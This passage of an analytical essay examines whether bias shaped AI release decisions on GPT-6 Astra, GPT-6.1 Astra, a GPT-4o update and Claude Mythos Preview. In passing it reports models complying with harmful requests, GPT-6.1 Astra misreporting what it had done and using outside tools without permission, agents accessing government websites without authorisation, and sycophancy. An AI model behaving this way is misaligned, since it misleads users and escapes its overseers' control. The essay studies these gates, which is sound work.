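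Astra complied with 8.5 percent of these requests, compared with 41 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about a fifth as often. But Astra is also more dangerous when tricked, and if each failure did more than five times as much harm, the total harm would still be greater. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring outside the model, which should catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

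A score of zero is encouraging but not conclusive. For example, zero attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. OpenAI also based the simulations on the July break-in at Hugging Face, so they mainly test for a kind of misbehaviour that the company already knew to look for.

By this point OpenAI had spent a great deal on the model, which its *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the product of "years of research and big bets". Waiting would also have been expensive. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, within hours of OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

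These pressures didn't stop OpenAI from slowing down. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It announced some of this just after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. If fear of falling behind had controlled the decision, OpenAI probably wouldn't have slowed down.

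The last few days before the release are harder to judge. On 1 September, OpenAI was carrying out a new round of red teaming and wouldn't say exactly when it would release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow in the coming days. The red teamers may have finished by then, or OpenAI may have thought it could fix any new problem during the staged rollout. But if the remaining tests could have changed the decision, OpenAI should have waited for them.

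Sunk costs and nearness to completion could have influenced OpenAI's final judgement that the safeguards were good enough. The delay might have added to this, because people who have spent weeks on extra protection may feel they have earned the right to launch, whether or not the work made the model safer. There is no direct evidence that anyone at OpenAI thought this way, and an unbiased company might also have chosen stronger safeguards with limited access.

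### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Gangwar notes that the company could have announced the model at its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the news of the decision.

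The new model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model wasn't reliable enough to release.

This case shows that a late gate can still stop a release, and that sunk costs and launch dates don't always outweigh bad test results. OpenAI had built the model, the launch was close, and a large audience was about to gather, but OpenAI did not release it.

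OpenAI had also held a model back at a late stage before. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, it delayed a model with publicly downloadable weights to run more safety tests. This was the model's second delay, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Another test is more valuable for such a model because the company can't recall it after release.

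But OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that its decisions are free of bias, because it gave up unusually little by refusing. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so customers lost only the improvement. The company also had another new model, described on 29 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026). And it was working on future models that it expected to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers wouldn't have to wait indefinitely for something better.

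An existing model also lowers the release threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold falls from 4.8 percent to 1 percent if the existing model already provides four-fifths of the benefit and the possible harm is unchanged.

Now imagine a committee so eager to launch that it always uses a threshold four times too high. Faced with a model that has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, it will make these decisions:

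| Situation | Correct threshold | Eager committee's threshold | Correct decision | Eager committee's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No similar model on sale | 4.8% | 19.0% | Hold | Release |
| Predecessor on sale | 1.0% | 4.0% | Hold | Hold |

The committee is equally biased in both situations, but an outsider who saw only the second decision would think it was careful. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is therefore good evidence against an overwhelming bias but weak evidence against a moderate one.

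The timing also made caution more attractive, because releasing a model known to overstep its instructions would have been especially embarrassing then. OpenAI's September pause in training was still in force, and the company had disclosed that some agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont (2026) adds, in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined calls for a slowdown.

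A clear decline in honesty is a good reason to hold a model back, so bias isn't needed to explain the decision. Having just approved three other models could also have made a difference, since one approval may make the next less likely, as with the asylum judges and loan officers. OpenAI had also described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, so its successor had a high standard to meet.

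News organisations disagreed about whether the decision was final. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while Beaumont called it a delay. Either way, OpenAI could apply what it had learned to its next model, so it may never have felt that it was wasting its investment.

### Claude Mythos Preview

There is less public information about Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. foxxelabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating*, an article on a minor technology site, reported in April that Anthropic was keeping the model private because of the risk of exploitation. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and an executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

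Anthropic hasn't said what it had spent on the model or whether it had planned a date for a public launch. It gave up some sales and some of the benefits of wider use by holding back. But a restricted release brings in some customers and publicity, and it lets defenders look for flaws in their systems before attackers get similar help. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two decisions.

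The suspected biases aren't needed to explain this choice. In the earlier example, restricting access kept half of a safe model's benefit and prevented 80 percent of an unsafe one's harm. With those figures, full release is best if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 3 percent, restricted access is best between 3 and 11 percent, and a complete hold is best above 11 percent. An impartial company with a powerful but risky model could easily be in the middle range.

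A restricted release can still be a mistake, because it gives a committee a comfortable way to avoid refusing. If a model has a 15 percent chance of being unsafe, the company should withhold it completely. Deciders who can't bear to waste the work may restrict access instead and feel that they have been careful. Outsiders would probably agree, since the decision looks cautious next to a full launch. There is no evidence that this happened with Mythos Preview, but a compromise doesn't prove that the deciders weighed the evidence well.

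Anthropic released the safer public version about two months after the restricted model, which is modestly reassuring about launch pressure. People wanted the model and rivals were moving quickly, yet Anthropic didn't offer the same version to everyone. It is unclear how much this was due to its rules, to having an acceptable compromise available, or to fear of how regulators would respond if criminals used the model.

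### How well each mechanism fits

The table sets the four decisions against the main mechanisms and adds an explanation for each that doesn't involve any bias.

| Explanation | GPT-4o update | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Checks with a shared blind spot | Good fit | Possible | Tests found the problem | Unknown |
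| Sunk costs or nearness to the finish | Poor fit | Possible | Didn't prevent refusal | Unknown |
| Attachment to the project | Unknown | Possible | Didn't prevent refusal | Unknown |
| Launch date or rivals | No evidence | Possible | Didn't prevent refusal | Didn't force a full release |
| No bias | Tests and users were positive | Stronger safeguards and limited access | Worse conduct than its predecessor | Limited access kept some benefits |

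Companies don't publish how long their committees had been working when they made a release decision, so the lack of evidence about fatigue means very little. The closest evidence is newspaper reporting on the hurried testing of GPT-4o in 2024, which concerned the testers more than the people who made the release decision.

The most useful comparison is between the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back. In both cases an earlier version was already in use, so OpenAI had little to lose by holding back the new one, and this can't fully explain why it made different decisions. Testers had only an impression that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests designed to measure the problem. The possible harm from GPT-6.1 Astra was also greater, because it could do much more without supervision.

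OpenAI's rules had changed as well. When it released the GPT-4o update, it used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. A week later, it said it would treat deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Deception was one of the two reasons it gave for refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI might have refused under the old rules too, but the case is some evidence that a rule written after one mistake can help with a later decision.

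If this reading is right, the quality of the tests may matter more than the mood of the people at the final meeting. In one case, a clear bad result persuaded deciders who had strong reasons to launch. In the other, the deciders had little to lose by waiting, but the bad result was vague and did not persuade them. Two cases are far too few to establish this pattern. A company could check its own records to see whether it more often overruled doubts that came without a number.

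### Limits of the record

Four decisions are a tiny sample, and three of them come from one company. They are also known partly because they were unusual. The decision on the GPT-4o update became public because the update failed, and the one on GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a newspaper report. Ordinary approvals, in which a committee releases a good model after reading a good file, attract much less attention.

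No company publishes how many models reached its final gate or what it decided about each. Zeff calls the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra rare, but rarity alone doesn't show how well the gate works. The gate worked perfectly if OpenAI refused the only model that deserved refusal in the past two years, but it usually failed if four deserved refusal and OpenAI refused one. The public record could look the same in either case, at least until one of the other three did visible harm. Companies may also have refused models without telling anyone, which would make their gates stricter than they appear.

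Most of the details come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update is unusually candid about a mistake, but the company chose what to include. *Path to Astra* explained a release OpenAI was about to make, so the company had an interest in presenting its safeguards as adequate. Small discrepancies are also hard to resolve from outside. Two days after the 56 percent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was published, the launch post gave 48 percent for what appears to be the same test. OpenAI may have repeated the test or scored it differently, and Astra's result was zero both times.

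Anyone judging these decisions knows at least some of what happened next. The testers' unease about GPT-4o looks important now because the update failed. If testers had voiced the same unease about several updates that turned out well, OpenAI would have had good reason to give it little weight. The opposite mistake is possible with GPT-6 Astra. Even if the model had a 15 percent chance of being unsafe, which is far too high for a full release, it would still probably prove harmless, and people would remember the launch as a success.

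OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving outside reviewers the pre-launch files for all of GPT-4o's major updates, without saying which one it later withdrew. If the reviewers singled out the April 2025 update, the evidence at the time was enough to justify a hold. If they couldn't tell it from the others, the people who approved it were less at fault than they now seem, and OpenAI's main mistake was not having a test for sycophancy.
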